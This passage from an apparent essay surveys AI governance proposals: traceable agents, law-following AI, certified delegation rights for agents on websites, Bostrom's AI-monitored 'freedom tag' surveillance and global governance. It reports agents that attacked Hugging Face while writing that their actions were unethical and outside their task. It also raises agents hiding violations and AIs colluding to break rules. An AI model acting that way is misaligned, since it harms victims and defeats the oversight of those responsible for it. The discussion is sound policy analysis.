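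Traceability would help most when the responsible person can pay for the damage or fears punishment. It could shorten investigations like the one at Hugging Face and show who is responsible when agents hire other agents. But somebody running an open-weight model at home could remove its identification, so banks, power companies and other agents would have to refuse high-stakes requests from agents without any. Traceability also won't deter a person who wants to release a pathogen and doesn't expect to survive.

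Ball also wants individuals to be held responsible for misusing AI, and any collective action on the most serious risks to be as narrow and modest as possible. He accepts that his principles conflict. A narrow rule might cover an agent that unlocks doors but not one that designs proteins on its owner's computer, since no bystander has yet been affected. To cover the protein design, the government would have to look into the kind of private use that Ball wants to protect.

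Law-following AI would prevent some crimes instead of tracing them. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They warn against "AI henchmen", agents that would commit any crime their principal ordered. A law-following agent would refuse to forge the tenant's photograph even if she insisted.

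The proposal matters most for governments, and it is one of the few that directly address Ball's fear of a state that no longer needs its people's cooperation. If a president ordered a police force of law-following AIs to arrest opposition leaders, the AIs would refuse, as human officers might today.

This protection works only if the law restrains the ruler. A government that could quickly rewrite the law and have every machine obey it would be more dangerous than one that relied on reluctant human police. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents to follow core parts of constitutional as well as criminal law. Somebody would still have to interpret the constitution in a crisis, and whoever controlled the agents' training might be able to change what the agents treat as legal.

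AI agents that obeyed every law to the letter would also make life stricter than lawmakers intended. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software because it rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Bullock and colleagues point out that the law gives the police discretion over such cases, and that enforcing it perfectly against people would seem draconian. One possible benefit, they say, is that strict machines would reveal bad laws and press legislators to change them. Until that happened, a law-following agent might refuse to do things that everyone around its user did freely.

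O'Keefe and colleagues' rule also assumes that developers can train agents to follow it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that their actions were unethical and outside their task, but went ahead anyway. More capable agents might understand the law better, but they would also be better at finding loopholes and hiding violations. If developers can't train agents to obey the law, legal duties will work no better than any other instruction.

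Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, doubt that lawmakers can keep treating the most influential AI systems as tools. They would classify these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, and design checks and balances among all four. The classification reflects the power the systems hold in practice and doesn't imply that they are conscious or deserve rights. It could help lawmakers notice an AI that shapes the opinions of millions without committing any crime, but it could also give a company an excuse to blame the AI. Ball's rule would prevent that by always tracing an action back to people.

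### Who may shut an agent out

An agent that obeys both the law and its user may still be unable to help if websites block it. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) examine who should decide whether a user's agent may operate her account. They define a delegation right as her authority to have an automated proxy do what she is allowed to do on a site herself. She can withdraw this authority at any time, and the agent can't exceed her permissions or evade the site's security.

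Suppose an agent that handles rental applications would be worth $100 a year to each user of a rental website, and would cost $60 to build and run. If the website can block agents, it can wait until the developer has spent the $60 and then demand half of the $100. A developer who expects to lose $10 this way won't build the agent. Zhang and Xu call the website's power to block agents platform control, and accept that it is partly legitimate, because a website has to protect its systems and its other users.

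If the website had no right to refuse the agent, the developer would build it, but might do so carelessly. Suppose a $5 safeguard would prevent $20 of harm to other users' privacy. The developer bears none of that harm, so it skips the safeguard. Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. The website must admit an agent that meets a standard for security, privacy and accountability, and may refuse any other. The developer then spends $65, including the $5 safeguard, to create $100 of value, and other users avoid the $20 of harm.

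The simulations that tested the idea used invented values, so they don't show how large the benefit would be on a real website. The certifier would also become powerful. If established companies wrote the standard, they could make certification so expensive that only their own agents passed. The certifier would also have to keep testing, because an agent that its developer updates every week may no longer behave as it did when it passed. The rule would still give users a legal claim against a platform that wants to choose their agent for them, which neither cheap AI nor open weights can provide.

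### A camera around every neck

None of these rules reliably stops a person who can build a civilisation-ending weapon at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers four remedies for a world in which many people could build one: restricting technological development, changing people so that fewer of them want to do harm, preventive policing that stops attacks before they happen, and effective global governance. He doubts that either of the first two would be enough, and concentrates on the other two.

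He describes an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag." Its cameras and microphones point in all directions and send encrypted recordings to computers, where AI looks for signs of forbidden activity. If it finds any, a human officer reviews the recording and decides what to do. Software blurs intimate details and can hide people's faces, and both AI and humans watch the officers for abuse.

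The system would be easy to staff. Suppose the AI wrongly raised an alarm about each of 8 billion people once every ten years. That would produce about 2.2 million false alarms a day. If an officer could review 50 a day, the world would need around 44,000 officers, roughly as many as a large city's police force. Most people would hardly notice the interruptions. The bigger obstacle than staffing is the power that the system would give to whoever ran it. Better AI would make this worse, because with fewer officers there would be fewer people who might refuse to take part in a crime.

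Bostrom argues that such a system might be the only thing that could save civilisation if someone discovered a weapon as easy to make as his imagined nuclear bomb, but he doesn't claim that governments should build it now. They could also prepare the system and leave it switched off, though he warns that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to switch it on.

Global governance addresses two dangers that domestic surveillance leaves. One state that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others, and rival states could still destroy one another. A world authority could be the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lack, and could enforce a settlement that a declining country and a rising one both prefer to war. But it would make the world unipolar. If it became tyrannical, it might last indefinitely, because unlike a national government it would have no foreign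 rivals and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

Supporters of distribution can fairly object that this remedy concentrates power, which is what they most want to prevent. Bostrom can reply that liberty is of little use to people who die in a free society. The choice depends on how likely technology is to give many people the means to destroy civilisation, and how likely a power strong enough to stop them is to become a tyranny. Nobody can estimate either probability well, and better AI could raise both.

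*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an alternative in which AIs with different goals cooperate to restrain any AI that turns against the rest. This "AI Leviathan" might respond faster than a human government, and no single state would own it. The paper names concentrated power, collusion and failure of the whole system as risks. Cooperation among agents also made the Hugging Face attack so effective, so people would need some way to distinguish AIs that are cooperating to enforce the rules from AIs that are conspiring to break them.

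A less drastic way to limit the danger is to restrict what surveillance can reveal. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its operation, and showing each official only the information they need. Bullock and colleagues recommend similar methods, including ways to share one fact from a set of data without revealing the rest. For instance, a company that makes synthetic DNA could check each order against a secret list of dangerous sequences. The police would learn about an order only if it matched, and the company would never see the list.

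Checking orders for genetic sequences against a list of dangerous pathogens works when the authorities know what they are looking for. A new pathogen may not be on the list, and an AI could help an attacker disguise a known one or split it across several orders. The checker would then have to judge what a sequence might do, which takes more information and discretion. Each improvement in attackers' methods would give the authorities a reason to widen the search, so a body outside the police, such as a court or an elected committee, would need the power to refuse a wider search.

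Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests giving the body that oversees the surveillance system its own powerful AI, so that it could inspect the system as thoroughly as the system monitors everyone else. Setting this up would take years of law-making and testing, but after a catastrophe a government might install the cameras in weeks. The people who could have restrained the government would probably be urging it to act quickly.
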